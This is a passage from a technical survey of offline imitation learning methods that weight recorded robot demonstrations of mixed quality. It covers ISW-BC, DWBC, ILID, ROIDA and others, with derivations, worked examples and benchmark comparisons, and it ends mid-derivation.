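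In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) encountered the same failure in ORIL, a method that turns the classifier's output into a reward for reinforcement learning on recorded data. To counter it, they randomly distorted the images during training. They also trained the classifier on only half of the unlabelled recordings before scoring all of them, so that half of the scores were for samples it had never seen. To measure the effect of full memorisation, they ran a version with a reward of 1 for every expert state and 0 for every other state. On a simulated task called Slide, this version scored 58, compared with 173 for ORIL with both safeguards and 181 for expert-only cloning.

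They also tried to stop the classifier from relying on irrelevant cues. Nothing meaningful has happened in the first 10 observations of an episode, so a sound classifier shouldn't be able to tell the datasets apart there. Whenever the expert's early observations scored higher on average than the supplementary ones, the method reversed the classifier's loss on early observations to make it unlearn the difference. The score on Slide rose from 173 to 224, but on a banana-stacking task it fell from 232 to 178. Comparing the early scores is useful even without reversing the loss, because a laboratory can do it in minutes on any trained classifier.

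### Expert-like samples with a negative label

The classifier trains with the 50 clean successes in the mug pool labeled as negatives, which is correct for estimating w. In the worked example, half of the pool's pair-1 samples come from the supplementary data, and c is still 0.714, as the ratio requires. But it would be wrong to read c as the probability that a sample is good, because if all 1,010 mug recordings were as good as the operator's, c would be 0.5 for every one.

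ORIL does need an absolute score, because it uses the output as a reward. Żołna and colleagues therefore turned to positive-unlabelled learning, a family of methods for data in which some examples have a positive label and the rest have no label at all. Let p be the share of successes in the unlabelled data and R the model's output. If somebody had labelled the failures too, the natural loss would be

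p · E_E[−log R] + (1 − p) · E_F[−log(1 − R)],

where E_E and E_F are averages over successes and failures. Nobody has a set of failures to average over. But the unlabelled data is a mixture of the two, so for any function f, E_U[f] = p · E_E[f] + (1 − p) · E_F[f]. Solving for the failure term and substituting f = −log(1 − R) gives a loss that uses only the data at hand:

p · E_E[−log R] + E_U[−log(1 − R)] − p · E_E[−log(1 − R)].

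The last term cancels the penalty on successes in the unlabelled data. Minimising the loss separately for each pair gives R = p · d^E/d^U. This is the distribution ratio scaled by p, which makes it the probability that an unlabelled sample is a success.

The method's weakness is that p is unknown. If the pool in the worked example is the unlabelled data, at most 40% of it can be expert behaviour, because pair 1 makes up 0.32 of the pool and 0.8 of the expert's behaviour. With p = 0.4, R is 1, 0.4 and 0 for the three pairs. With p = 0.5, the formula gives 1.25 for pair 1, which is not a probability, and the loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as R for that pair approaches 1. Żołna and colleagues set p to 0.5 throughout, although only about a quarter of the episodes in their robot-arm datasets were successful.

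The corrected loss still produced better policies, raising the score from 173 to 214 on Slide and from 232 to 257 on the banana task. Reinforcement learning with the true rewards reached 312 and 300, respectively. So the correction helps when the output serves as a reward, even with a poor guess at p. There is less reason to expect a gain when the output only supplies weights, since c/(1 − c) already accounts for the hidden positives. The correction also doesn't prevent memorisation. For a pair that no demonstration contains, the recorded d̂^E is 0, so a lookup table trained with this loss again outputs 0.

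Xu and colleagues trained the classifier in DWBC with a similar loss, but also gave it the policy's log-probability of the action as an input. Li and colleagues object that the classifier's output then has no guaranteed connection to the distribution ratio.

### Too few positives

Even a smooth classifier has little expert data to learn from. The mug robot's 2,000 expert samples come from 10 recordings, and successive steps are nearly identical, so they carry far less information than 2,000 independent samples would. The formula for w amplifies the resulting errors when c is close to 1. If c moves from 0.95 to 0.98, w goes from 19 to 49, and a few such samples can dominate the policy's training. Signs of this problem are weights above 1/η, an average weight over the pool that is far from 1, and weights that change a lot when the classifier is retrained with a different random seed.

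Clipping the weights to a fixed range limits the damage from extreme values. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) gives a bound for choosing the range. It addresses datasets in which a share α of the trajectories has noisy actions, noisy states, shuffled next states or inverted rewards, and it uses a small, verified set of clean trajectories as the classifier's positives. The classifier scores whole trajectories, so it can pick up inconsistencies over time that a single step wouldn't show. But a novice's good approach to the mug then gets the same weight as the fumble that follows it. The clean set is used only to estimate the weights. The policy trains on the corrupted dataset, with the weights clipped to between 0.001 and 2.

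The bound on the gap between the weighted loss and the loss on clean data has three parts. Sampling error grows in proportion to the upper clip C. The classifier's error is multiplied by (1 + C)², the slope of c/(1 − c) where w = C. The last part is the bias from clipping true ratios above C. Raising C from 2 to 5 multiplies the classifier's part by four. Lowering C increases the bias, unless C is still at least 1/(1 − α), the largest value the true ratio can take, by the same argument as the cap of 1/η. An upper clip of 2 therefore introduces no bias until more than half of the data is corrupt. Even then, the bias may be harmless. If clean and corrupt trajectories never resemble each other, all the clean ones have the same true ratio, and clipping it from, say, 5 to 2 only rescales their weights.

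Pandian and Baheri tested four simulated robots with 20% to 100% of the trajectories corrupted. Weighted cloning kept over 80% of its clean-data return up to 60% corruption, where plain cloning kept about half. With light state noise it was 3–7% worse than the best alternative on two of the robots, because it had to estimate weights that were hardly needed. Their most striking result, which is also the least convincing, came when every trajectory had noisy actions. Weighted cloning still earned over 10,000 on the HalfCheetah, against about 2,500 for plain cloning. The dataset then had no clean trajectories for the weights to favour, so picking out clean data can't explain the difference. The clean set was always 20% of the expert trajectories, so the experiments don't show how few would have been enough.

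Yoon and Seo attack the shortage of positives directly. Their method, RAIL, adds a second term to the classifier's loss that pulls c towards a rough estimate of its correct value:

λ × average of (c(s,a) − p_E/(p_E + p_S))².

Here p_E and p_S are separate density estimates for the expert and the supplementary data, which the classifier was meant to make unnecessary. Each estimate multiplies the density of the state by the probability of the action. The state density comes from a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of bell curves fitted to the data, and the action probability comes from a policy cloned from that dataset alone. These estimates are crude but smooth, so a good sample near the demonstrations receives a sensible target even if no demonstration contains it. They mainly guide early training, since the coefficient λ is 1 for the first 10,000 steps and falls to about 0.1 by step 20,000.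 Yoon and Seo prove that c approaches the correct value as λ grows, but only if the density estimates are accurate, which is hard to achieve in high dimensions.

They compared classifiers with and without the extra term for several sizes of expert set, each with a million supplementary samples. The loss on evaluation data fell faster and more steadily with the term, and the advantage was clearest when the expert set was much smaller than the supplementary one. To test whether the term also improves the policy, they added it to Li and colleagues' weighted cloning, with 10,000 expert samples. Scores on four simulated robots rose by 3.2 to 5.6 points, on a scale where 100 is expert level. The gains were consistent but modest, and the policy test used only one size of expert set.

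Anyone implementing RAIL should use the plain classifier loss from the paper's appendix. The main-text version multiplies the negative term by d^S/d^E, so its optimum gives the square of the ratio.

Yoon and Seo also acknowledge that the density estimates work best if the supplementary data visits states that the expert doesn't, and covers them fairly evenly. Taken literally, this would leave no expert-like samples in the extra data to upweight. The mug recordings break the assumption anyway, since all of them presumably start with the arm in the same place and the mug on the same table. The two density estimates would be hardest to tell apart in those starting states.

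## Behaviour cloning with weighted samples

Once every pooled sample has an estimated weight, behaviour cloning can use the weights by multiplying each sample's loss by its weight. Xu and colleagues write the general form as minimising the average of −f(s,a)·log π(a|s) over the pool, for some weight function f. Setting f to 1 everywhere gives pooled cloning. A 2021 method for noisy demonstrations sets f to the probability that an earlier version of the policy gave to the recorded action, which works only if most of the pool is expert data. ORIL keeps only the samples that a learned value function rates above the current policy, so it has to train that value function first. The two methods below, ISW-BC and DWBC, get f from a classifier, so they need neither a mostly expert pool nor a value function.

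### ISW-BC

Li and colleagues use the distribution ratio w = d^E/d^U as the weight. They call the method ISW-BC, for importance-sampling-weighted behaviour cloning. It has four steps:

1. Pool the expert and supplementary data into D_U.
2. Train a classifier c with the expert data as positives and the whole pool as negatives.
3. Compute w(s,a) = c/(1 − c) for every sample in the pool.
4. Clone the pool with the weighted loss, leaving out samples whose weight is below a threshold δ:

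minimise over π: the average of −w(s,a)·log π(a|s) over the samples in D_U with w(s,a) ≥ δ.

In the earlier one-state example, the pool held 50 samples, 30 of them with the correct action a, and the pooled clone chose a with probability 0.6. The exact weights are 1/0.6 = 1.67 for a and 0 for every other action, so the weighted clone always chooses a. If an imperfect classifier instead gives the 20 wrong samples a weight of 0.3 each, their total weight is 6, against 50 for the correct samples, and the clone chooses a with probability 0.89. A threshold of δ = 0.5 would bring that probability back to 1.

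The classifier's training doesn't involve the policy, so both training runs are ordinary supervised learning. However, most samples in a batch can have weights so low that they contribute little to training. If only 60 of the 1,010 mug recordings are good, a batch of 256 samples contains about 15 useful ones. Drawing samples with probability proportional to w, and then weighting them equally, gives the same average loss and avoids this waste.

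### What each extra recording is worth

Li and colleagues prove that the imitation gap of ISW-BC is at most of order

|S|H²/(N_E + N_S/μ),

where μ is the coverage coefficient, the largest value of d^E/d^S over the expert's state-action pairs, here taken separately at each time step. Expert-only cloning has the bound |S|H²/N_E, so each supplementary trajectory counts as 1/μ of an expert one. The term (1−η)(V_E − V_S), which pooled cloning can never get rid of, is gone.

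For the mug robot, N_E = 10 and N_S = 1,000. With μ = 50, the effective number of demonstrations is 10 + 1,000/50 = 30, and the bound falls to a third of its expert-only value. If 50 of the 1,000 supplementary recordings were exactly like the operator's and the other 950 never matched the operator's action in a state the operator visits, μ would be 20. The effective number would then be 60, which is the 10 expert demonstrations plus the 50 good recordings.

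The proof uses the same arithmetic as the bound for plain cloning. With the right threshold, every sample kept in an expert state has the expert's action, so the clone errs only where the pool doesn't contain that action. Each expert state-action pair's probability in the pool is at least η + (1−η)/μ times its probability under the expert. A pair that has probability x in the pool is missing from all N_tot trajectories with probability (1−x)^N_tot, and x(1−x)^N_tot is never more than 4/(9N_tot). Summing over states and steps, and counting up to H lost steps for each error, gives the bound with a constant of 4/9.

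Since μ is the maximum ratio, one move that is rare in the supplementary data can make it large. Suppose the operator regrasps the mug in one demonstration out of ten, but only one in a thousand of the other recordings contains that move. The ratio for the regrasp is 100, so the extra data counts for only 10 demonstrations in the bound, however well it covers the rest of the task. The bound is pessimistic because its proof applies the worst ratio to every state. If the supplementary policy never makes the move, μ is infinite and the bound is no better than for the 10 demonstrations alone.

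The classifier gives a rough estimate of μ. A sample's weight w converts to the ratio d^E/d^S = (1−η)w/(1−ηw), so an expert sample with w = 34 in the mug pool has a ratio of about 50. Expert samples with weights near the cap of 101 are moves that the extra recordings hardly ever contain. A high percentile of the weights is a safer guide than the largest one, which is likely to be an estimation error.

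The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The expert is deterministic, and μ is finite.
- The classifier works on fixed features, and some linear rule on those features puts all expert-style samples on one side and all others on the other. The learned classifier also has to be close enough to that rule, which is the inequality that is hard to check in practice.
- Somebody knows a value of δ that lies between the weights of the two groups.
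- The policy is a table with its own row for every state and time step.

The most important assumption is that δ is known. In the proof, this threshold removes every bad sample and the sizes of the remaining weights don't matter, so the guarantee comes from filtering and would also hold for unweighted cloning of the filtered data. In their robot experiments, however, Li and colleagues set δ to 0, which removes nothing because no weight is negative. In their small worked example, the classifier gave the good supplementary sample a weight of 1.2 and the bad one 0.6. If such samples occurred in equal numbers in one state, the clone would take the bad action a third of the time, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change that.

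A similar theorem for corrupted labels makes the same assumptions about features and threshold, but replaces 1/μ with the share of supplementary trajectories whose labels are clean. For non-tabular policies, Li and colleagues prove a bound only for cloning on expert data alone, but they expect the other bounds to carry over.

They also point out that ISW-BC resembles reward-weighted regression, a reinforcement learning method that clones actions with weights proportional to their exponentiated return. ISW-BC is the special case in which the reward is log w and only the current step's reward counts, so it weights an action by how much it looks like the expert's and ignores its later consequences.

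### DWBC

Xu and colleagues published DWBC a year earlier. They start from the positive-unlabelled classifier loss, where p is the assumed share of expert behaviour in the supplementary data. In addition to the state and action, they give the classifier log π(a|s), the log-probability of the action under the current policy.

The state and action may not be enough for the classifier to tell good samples from bad, so it can help to add the probability the policy gives the action. Suppose the expert recordings cover only the end of the task, hanging the mug, and the supplementary data contains good and bad approaches. The classifier has no expert approach to compare with, and all the approaches start from similar states. A policy that is already decent should give the good approaches a higher probability, and the classifier can use that. In this example, though, the policy has also seen no labelled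 approach, so its probabilities are of little use until training is well under way.

Because π is now an input to the classifier, changing the policy changes the classifier's loss. Xu and colleagues let the policy push that loss up, a form of worst-case training meant to make the classifier more robust. They show that this amounts to adding a correction to the cloning loss, and the corrected loss is again weighted cloning, with

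- weight α − p/(c(1−c)) for expert samples,
- weight 1/(1−c) for supplementary samples,

where α is a constant that the user sets. They clip c to between 0.1 and 0.9 and average over the two datasets separately. With p = 0.5 and α = 7, chosen here for illustration, the weights are:

| Classifier output c | Expert sample | Supplementary sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 10 |

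One reason these weights differ from the distribution ratio is their formula. A supplementary sample that the expert would never produce has a ratio of 0, but its weight here is always at least 1.1. In the one-state example, an ideal classifier trained with p = 0.5 would give the correct supplementary samples a weight of 10 and the wrong ones 1.1. The clone would then choose action a with probability 0.92, even with unlimited data.

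The other reason is the extra input, log π(a|s). For a fixed policy it adds no information, because the state and action determine it. But the policy changes throughout training, and a network with limited data may use the log-probability as a shortcut. Actions the policy already favours then look more expert-like and get more weight, so the policy favours them even more. Li and colleagues object that the extra input breaks the link with the ratio, and they warn that such rules may fail to recover the expert's policy even with infinite data. They make the same complaint about the weights in DemoDICE, which are meant to match a compromise between the expert's distribution and the pool's.

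The DWBC paper requires only α ≥ 1, but with α = 1 and p = 0.5 every expert sample has a negative weight, so training would push the policy away from the operator's actions. Keeping all the expert weights positive requires α > 11.1p.

### Tests on simulated robots

Li and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated walking robots. They trained an expert for each robot with a million steps of reinforcement learning and gave every method one expert trajectory. The supplementary data came in two versions. "Full replay" was the log of the expert's training, about a million samples from over 1,000 trajectories. "Noisy expert" was 10 clean expert trajectories plus 5 in which random actions replaced the expert's actions.

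All policies were small networks with two hidden layers. For DemoDICE and DWBC, the researchers ran the original code with its default settings, after trying others and finding none better. The table shows the mean return over five random seeds, on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert 100%.

| Data | Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
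| Expert only | BC | 1,759 | 931 | 2,468 | 1,738 | 38% |
| Full replay | Pooled cloning | 4,932 | 10,566 | 3,241 | 4,462 | 92% |
| | DemoDICE | 5,000 | 10,781 | 3,394 | 4,537 | 94% |
| | DWBC | 2,951 | 1,485 | 2,567 | 1,572 | 44% |
| | ISW-BC | 4,933 | 10,786 | 3,434 | 4,475 | 94% |
| Noisy expert | Pooled cloning | 3,259 | 5,561 | 558 | 518 | 35% |
| | DemoDICE | 2,523 | 6,020 | 1,990 | 1,685 | 49% |
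| | DWBC | 3,270 | 5,688 | 3,317 | 1,985 | 62% |
| | ISW-BC | 3,075 | 9,284 | 2,624 | 2,859 | 69% |

Under full replay, nearly all of the gain comes from the extra data rather than the weights. The training agent reached expert level quickly, so most of its logged data is good, and pooled cloning already reaches 92%. Anyone with data like this can skip the classifier.

DWBC gains almost nothing from the same data, plausibly because it averages over the two datasets separately. With the illustrative settings above and c = 0.5, the single expert trajectory would supply about 70% of the loss, compared with 0.1% in pooled cloning. The policy would then depend mostly on that trajectory, much as in expert-only cloning, and the two methods' scores are close (44% for DWBC and 38% for expert-only cloning).

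Relying on the expert trajectory helps more when the other data is corrupt, and DWBC ranks second in that setting. Pooled cloning falls slightly below expert-only cloning on average, but it does better on the Ant and the HalfCheetah and much worse on the Hopper and the Walker. A footnote in the paper lists the Walker instead of the HalfCheetah as a robot where pooling wins, but this doesn't match the returns. ISW-BC beats expert-only cloning on all four robots, but DWBC does best on the Hopper, and pooled cloning does about as well as either method on the Ant.

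ISW-BC's seven-point lead over DWBC comes entirely from the HalfCheetah. On the other three robots, ISW-BC averages about 64% and DWBC about 65%.

In the test with 10 expert and 10 random trajectories, where pooled cloning scored 51%, the weights helped much more:

| Robot | Pooled cloning | DWBC | DemoDICE | ISW-BC | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,316 | 3,447 | 4,097 | 4,467 | 5,229 |
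| HalfCheetah | −14 | 5,307 | 7,401 | 8,697 | 11,115 |
| Hopper | 3,401 | 3,286 | 3,556 | 3,584 | 3,589 |
| Walker | 1,189 | 1,451 | 4,451 | 4,528 | 5,082 |
| Average | 51% | 59% | 83% | 88% | 100% |

This set and the noisy-expert set each contain 11 clean trajectories, counting the labelled one. In theory, both also provide an effective 11 demonstrations if a random policy never happens to match the expert. ISW-BC nevertheless scored 88% on this set and 69% on the noisy-expert set, presumably because of the classifier. A random policy soon leaves the expert's path, so its samples are easy to recognise by their states. The corrupted trajectories share every state with the expert, so the classifier, trained on a single expert trajectory, has to recognise corrupted samples by their actions alone.

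### Atari games and images

The Atari test covered five games, with video frames as input. The expert data came from the end of a game-playing agent's training log, and the supplementary data, four times as large, came from slightly earlier. In the noisy version, a quarter of the supplementary data had random action labels.

| Method | Full replay | Noisy expert |
|---|---|---|
| BC on the expert data | 32% | 32% |
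| Pooled cloning | 50% | 27% |
| DemoDICE | 48% | 31% |
| DWBC | 7% | 16% |
| ISW-BC | 50% | 36% |

The Atari results follow the same pattern as the robot results, with smaller gains. ISW-BC ties with pooling when the extra data is good. With noisy labels, it beats expert-only cloning on all five games, but only by four points on average. DWBC does worse than expert-only cloning. That result is less trustworthy than the robot one, because Li and colleagues had to adapt DWBC and DemoDICE to Atari themselves.

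ISW-BC also benefited from settings tuned to each kind of data. Li and colleagues adjusted the classifier's depth and set the minimum weight to 0 on the replay data and 0.2 on the noisy data. Someone who doesn't know how bad the extra recordings are can't choose between these settings in advance.

In the image test, all methods sorted pictures into 10 classes using features from a frozen, pretrained network. One picture style served as expert data and five others as supplementary data. Average accuracy was 84.1% with expert-only training, slightly lower with pooling, 84.8% with DWBC and 85.2% with ISW-BC. Accuracy improved most on sketches, from 87.6% to 89.6%.

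Quickdraw, a collection of crude line doodles, was the exception. Expert-only training reached 85.6%, and all three ways of using the other styles did worse: 84.8% for pooling, 85.0% for ISW-BC and 85.1% for DWBC. Photographs and paintings contain almost nothing that looks like a doodle, so the coverage coefficient is close to infinite and the theory predicts no gain. It doesn't predict the loss, which probably comes from imperfect weights and shared parameters. Infographics also look unlike the other styles, but ISW-BC gained 1.7 points on them and even pooling gained half a point. Expert-only accuracy on infographics was just 55.8%, so the classifier had much more to learn from any extra picture.

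### Later comparisons

Few independent tests of these methods exist, and most omit ISW-BC. DWBC is the more common baseline. In *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023), DWBC did worse than the proposed method in the settings tested, even though DWBC had expert actions and the proposed method did not. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching* (2025) and *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* both use DWBC and DemoDICE as baselines, but not ISW-BC. The latter compares success rates on eight tasks, with five seeds and 50 trial runs each, and describes its methods as competitive with the baselines.

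*Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) has the most informative comparison, covering 18 datasets for simulated walking, hand manipulation and kitchen tasks. In the walking tasks, each method had one labelled expert trajectory and an unlabelled pool that combined 30 expert trajectories with a whole benchmark dataset of random or mediocre behaviour. The comparison omits plain DWBC because ILID, a later method that also weights data with a classifier, had already beaten it.

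On a scale where an expert scores about 100, cloning the one expert trajectory averaged 2.9, cloning the unlabelled data averaged 26.4, and ILID averaged 32.4. On the eight walking datasets, ILID averaged about 67, against 37 for unweighted cloning. But on the eight hand datasets ILID never scored above 5.1, while unweighted cloning reached 56 on one of them. Unweighted cloning also scored higher on both kitchen datasets.

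Hoang and colleagues also built DWBC-GB, a version of DWBC that additionally learns from 10 trajectories labelled as bad. It averaged 9.2. They designed it as a simple baseline, so this score is weak evidence of how well the published DWBC performs.

Their own method did far better on the same data. Without the bad trajectories it averaged 78.8, and it worked on most of the hand tasks. It starts from the ratio that ISW-BC uses, c/(1−c) from a classifier trained against the pool, but learns a value function from that ratio before cloning. This suggests that a single trajectory can train a good enough classifier even for a robot hand, and that much of the performance loss comes from using the classifier's output one step at a time. Running ISW-BC on these datasets would settle this, but the comparison doesn't include it.

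Yoon and Seo provide the best recent evidence in favour of weighted cloning, and it concerns robustness. Their RAIL uses the weights c/(1−c) with their additional classifier term. They trained on expert data plus a mixture of everything else in the benchmark, from random to near-expert behaviour, and then added random noise to the states during testing. Without noise, RAIL and expert-only cloning were within a point of each other on all four robots, since the expert data alone was enough to reach expert level. With moderate noise (a standard deviation of 0.1) the scores were:

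| Robot | BC on the expert data | Cloning with model-generated corrections | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 36 | 73 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 70 | 74 |
| Walker | 21 | 55 | 70 |
| Ant | 22 | 30 | 49 |

The middle column shows results for a method that learns the dynamics from the expert data and generates its own corrective samples. Real recordings from weak policies were more useful than the generated ones, especially on the Walker and the Ant. We can't tell from this experiment how much the weights contributed, because it didn't include a pooled clone, DWBC or unmodified ISW-BC. Yoon and Seo also object that the theory behind ISW-BC assumes the data covers everything the expert does, which is hard to arrange for real tasks.

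Yoon and Seo also found that broad data, even from random policies, beat data from near-expert policies alone. This is surprising because the exact ratio would be 0 for most of what a random policy does. The likely explanation is that a classifier's estimate is rarely exactly 0, and a weight matters only relative to the other weights in the same state. Where the expert has no samples, recordings with tiny weights can therefore still decide what the policy does. A threshold δ would delete these samples. It protects the policy in states that the expert visits, but leaves it without data for the states a disturbance might push the robot into.

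## Using good actions the expert never showed, and known failures

Weighted cloning favours samples that resemble the expert's, so it discards some of the most useful recordings, those that show how to recover from a mistake. Suppose the gripper has drifted two centimetres to the left, into a state x that none of the operator's 10 demonstrations contains. The other recordings pass through x 20 times. In 8 of them the novice steered right and returned to the operator's path one step later. In the other 12 the novice kept drifting and missed the rack. Because the expert never visited x, d^E is 0 for both actions and the exact weight w = c/(1 − c) is 0 for all 20 samples. A tabular clone trained with these weights has no data in x and picks at random among the five possible actions, so it steers right 20% of the time, compared with 40% for pooled cloning.

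In practice, a classifier gives such samples small but nonzero weights, and these need not be larger for the recoveries than for the misses. Telling the two apart takes other information, and the most obvious candidate is what happened next.

### Choosing actions by where they lead

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, judge an action by the states that follow it. In a state the expert never visited, their method, ILID, copies actions that lead back to states the expert did visit. It has three steps:

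1. Train a classifier on states alone, with the demonstrations as positives and the pool as negatives. Any supplementary state that scores above 0.2 counts as an expert state, which means it is at least a quarter as common in the expert data as in the pool.
2. For each expert state in a supplementary recording, select the state-action pairs from the K steps before it (K = 20 in the experiments).
3. Clone with two losses added together: the ISW-BC loss over the pool, and an ordinary cloning loss over the selected pairs whose own state is not an expert state.

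In the example, ILID selects the 8 recoveries and leaves out the 12 misses, so the clone always steers right. The condition in step 3 is there because a novice may take a bad action that leaves the operator's path and then return ten steps later. Without the condition, that action would compete with the operator's own. When Yue and colleagues removed the condition, training became unstable.

Their theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and an optimal, deterministic expert, so one demonstration from a starting state is enough to learn what to do from there. Errors can only come from starting states that no demonstration covers, where a clone may lose all H steps. If a recorded action leads from an uncovered starting state to one where a demonstration began, a policy can take that action and then copy the demonstration. This policy loses at most 1 + δ, where δ is the largest difference in the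 expert's return between two starting states. If δ is 5 for the mug robot, the loss is at most 6 of the 200 steps. The theorem covers only these one-step recoveries at the start of an episode, although the method selects up to 20 steps anywhere.

The experiments covered 21 simulated tasks, each with 1,000 low-quality trajectories. The table shows the average score for each group, on a scale where the expert scores 100.

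| Tasks | Expert trajectories | DWBC | ISW-BC | ILID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots (4) | 1 | 37 | 38 | 56 |
| Robot hand (4) | 10 | 13 | 9 | 45 |
| Mazes (3) | 1 | 7 | 7 | 59 |
| Kitchen (3) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Tasks with camera images (7) | 25 | 22 | 24 | 52 |

ILID scored best on every task except Hopper, where DWBC and ISW-BC beat it. The gains are largest in the mazes, where a robot that starts in the wrong corridor needs to find its way back. However, ILID failed on the hand tasks in the comparison by Hoang and colleagues, who gave it one demonstration instead of 10. A state classifier trained on one demonstration probably recognises too few expert states.

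Yue and colleagues acknowledge that ILID also needs the two datasets to share some states. If only the operator gets the mug near the rack, no recording shows a way back to that part of the task. The rule also treats all expert states alike, so a return to the first step of the task counts as much as a return to the last.

Random dynamics cause more trouble. Suppose a bad grasp has left the mug askew, and few recordings get back to the operator's path from there. A careful regrasp succeeds 90% of the time. Flicking the mug upright succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise knocks it off the table. The pool has 50 regrasps and 950 flicks. ILID selects the samples that got back, which are 45 regrasps and 95 flicks, so the clone regrasps only 32% of the time and recovers in 36% of attempts. That beats pooled cloning, which recovers 14% of the time, but choosing between the two actions at random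 would recover 50% of the time. ILID does worse than that because it ignores the 855 failed flicks in the recordings. With deterministic dynamics this can't happen, because an action that worked once works every time. Yue and colleagues cite the physics simulator behind their walking tasks as an example of deterministic dynamics, so their results there are weak evidence about tasks with random outcomes.

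### Learning the value of getting back

A value function solves this problem in principle because it averages over outcomes, including failures. Q(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) uses a value function in ROIDA, a method for extra data of unknown quality.

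ROIDA first trains a classifier with the positive-unlabelled loss that Żołna and colleagues used, assuming that half of the extra data is expert behaviour. It uses the log-odds of the classifier's output c, log(c/(1 − c)), as a reward, and clips c to between 0.1 and 0.9 to keep the reward between −2.2 and 2.2. Supplementary samples with a reward above 1 (c above 0.73) join the demonstrations in weighted cloning. ROIDA then trains Q on these rewards using every sample, including those left out of cloning, and adds a term to the policy's objective to favour actions with a high Q.

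The discount factor is 0.5, so each reward counts half as much as the one before it. A policy that stays on the expert's path earns 2.2 per step, which totals 4.4, and one that never gets back totals −4.4. In state x, steering right looks nothing like the expert's behavior and earns −2.2, but the next state is worth 4.4, so Q is −2.2 + 0.5 × 4.4 = 0. Drifting on has a Q of −4.4. For the askew mug, Q is about −0.4 for the regrasp and −4.0 for the flick, so ROIDA should choose correctly where ILID doesn't.

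The low discount factor limits how far this guidance reaches. If returning takes five steps, the first step is worth only 0.28 more than never returning, and at ten steps the difference is less than 0.01. Errors in Q could easily hide differences that small. The policy also chooses its own actions to maximise Q, and in unfamiliar states the data may not show what those actions do.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the number of expert trajectories hidden in the extra data. In the hardest setting, the extra data contained only 1,000 trajectories of random or mediocre behaviour. The methods also had 5 labelled demonstrations for walking robots and 50 for a robot hand. ROIDA's average score over eight tasks was 71, compared with 58 for DWBC and about 53 for cloning the demonstrations alone. This is good evidence that extra data can help even when it contains no expert trajectories.

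It is less clear whether the value function is responsible, because the ablations dropped the weighted cloning, the log-odds reward and the positive-unlabelled loss one at a time, but not Q. Dropping the weighted cloning lowered the Hopper's score from 85 to 42 in the setting with no hidden expert trajectories, so much of the score depended on cloning even there. The estimated reward is another weak point, since replacing it with the true rewards raised ROIDA's average on the Hopper from 87 to 99.

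### Ranking actions against the current policy

In *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker*, Fan, He and colleagues (2024) observe that a demonstration needn't be expert to be worth copying, as long as it is better than what the policy would do now. In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is its value minus the average value of the policy's own actions in the same state. Their method, ILMAR, aims to copy only actions with a positive advantage.

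Without rewards the advantage is unknown, so ILMAR trains a ranker that takes a state and two actions and estimates the probability that the first action is better. Its training pairs come from three assumptions:

- The expert's action beats the current policy's action.
- Any demonstrated action beats a random action.
- The current policy's action beats a random action.

A demonstrated action's weight is the estimated probability that it is better than the policy's action, or 0 if that probability is below one half. Mediocre demonstrations should therefore lose their weight as the policy improves. The sign of the ranker's loss is worth checking in any implementation, because minimising the formula printed in the paper would train the ranker to prefer the worse action.

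ILMAR also trains the ranker with a meta-goal. After each policy update, it measures how well the new policy predicts the demonstrations, then adjusts the ranker in the direction that would have improved that prediction.

The tests used one labelled demonstration and a pool of 400 expert trajectories mixed with weaker ones. The weaker trajectories came from policies at about 20% to 80% of expert performance. With 100 of them, pooled cloning scored 98 and every other method was within a point of that, except DWBC, which scored 66. With 1,600, ILMAR averaged 93 over four robots, compared with 77 for ISW-BC, 76 for DWBC and 71 for pooled cloning. ILMAR scored 88 without the meta-goal and 59 with the meta-goal alone.

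Fan and colleagues tuned the balance between the two signals separately for each robot in that setting, which favors ILMAR. In a fairer test with five demonstrations and fixed settings, ILMAR scored 91 and ISW-BC 85, but ISW-BC reached 90 with the meta-goal added. Most of ILMAR's advantage there therefore comes from the meta-goal, which other weighted methods can adopt. All of these pools contained 400 expert trajectories, so the experiments mainly tested filtering. They don't show how well ILMAR works when the extra data is good but never expert, which is the case that motivates it.

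The ranker learns nothing about consequences, because its training pairs contain no next states. For the askew mug, both the regrasp and the flick count as better than random, and no pair compares them with each other. If they end up with equal weights, the clone flicks 95% of the time, as it does with pooled cloning. The second assumption can also be false. A novice with a consistent bad habit may do worse than chance, and in recordings with corrupted labels the "demonstrated" actions are random.

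### Learning from labelled failures

Sometimes a laboratory knows which recordings are bad, since a dropped mug is easy to spot. Hoang and colleagues use such recordings in ContraDICE, which learns from a small good set, a small bad set and a large unlabelled pool. It looks for a state-action distribution d that is close to the good set's distribution d^G and far from the bad set's distribution d^B:

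minimise over d: KL(d‖d^G) − α·KL(d‖d^B).

KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p, a standard measure of how much p differs from q. The constant α sets how strongly training pushes the policy away from the bad set.

Pushing away from something can make the problem much harder to solve. Each KL term is convex in d, meaning bowl-shaped with no misleading dips, but subtracting one bowl from another can leave a hump. Written out, the objective is

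(1 − α)·Σ d log d − Σ d log d^G + α·Σ d log d^B.

The last two sums are linear in d, so all the curvature comes from the first. If α is at most 1, the objective is convex. If α is 2 and there are two actions, it has a local minimum at each extreme, so an optimiser may converge to always taking the wrong action. ContraDICE needs convexity because it solves the problem through its dual, and its algorithm requires α strictly below 1.

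The cancellation is specific to KL. With the chi-squared divergence, for example, the objective becomes Σ d²·(1/d^G − α/d^B) plus a constant. Its terms are concave instead of convex for pairs with d^B below α·d^G, which are the pairs that the expert favours and the failures rarely contain.

Hoang and colleagues also show that the objective is equivalent to staying close to the pool while earning a reward of

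log(d^G/d^U) − α·log(d^B/d^U).

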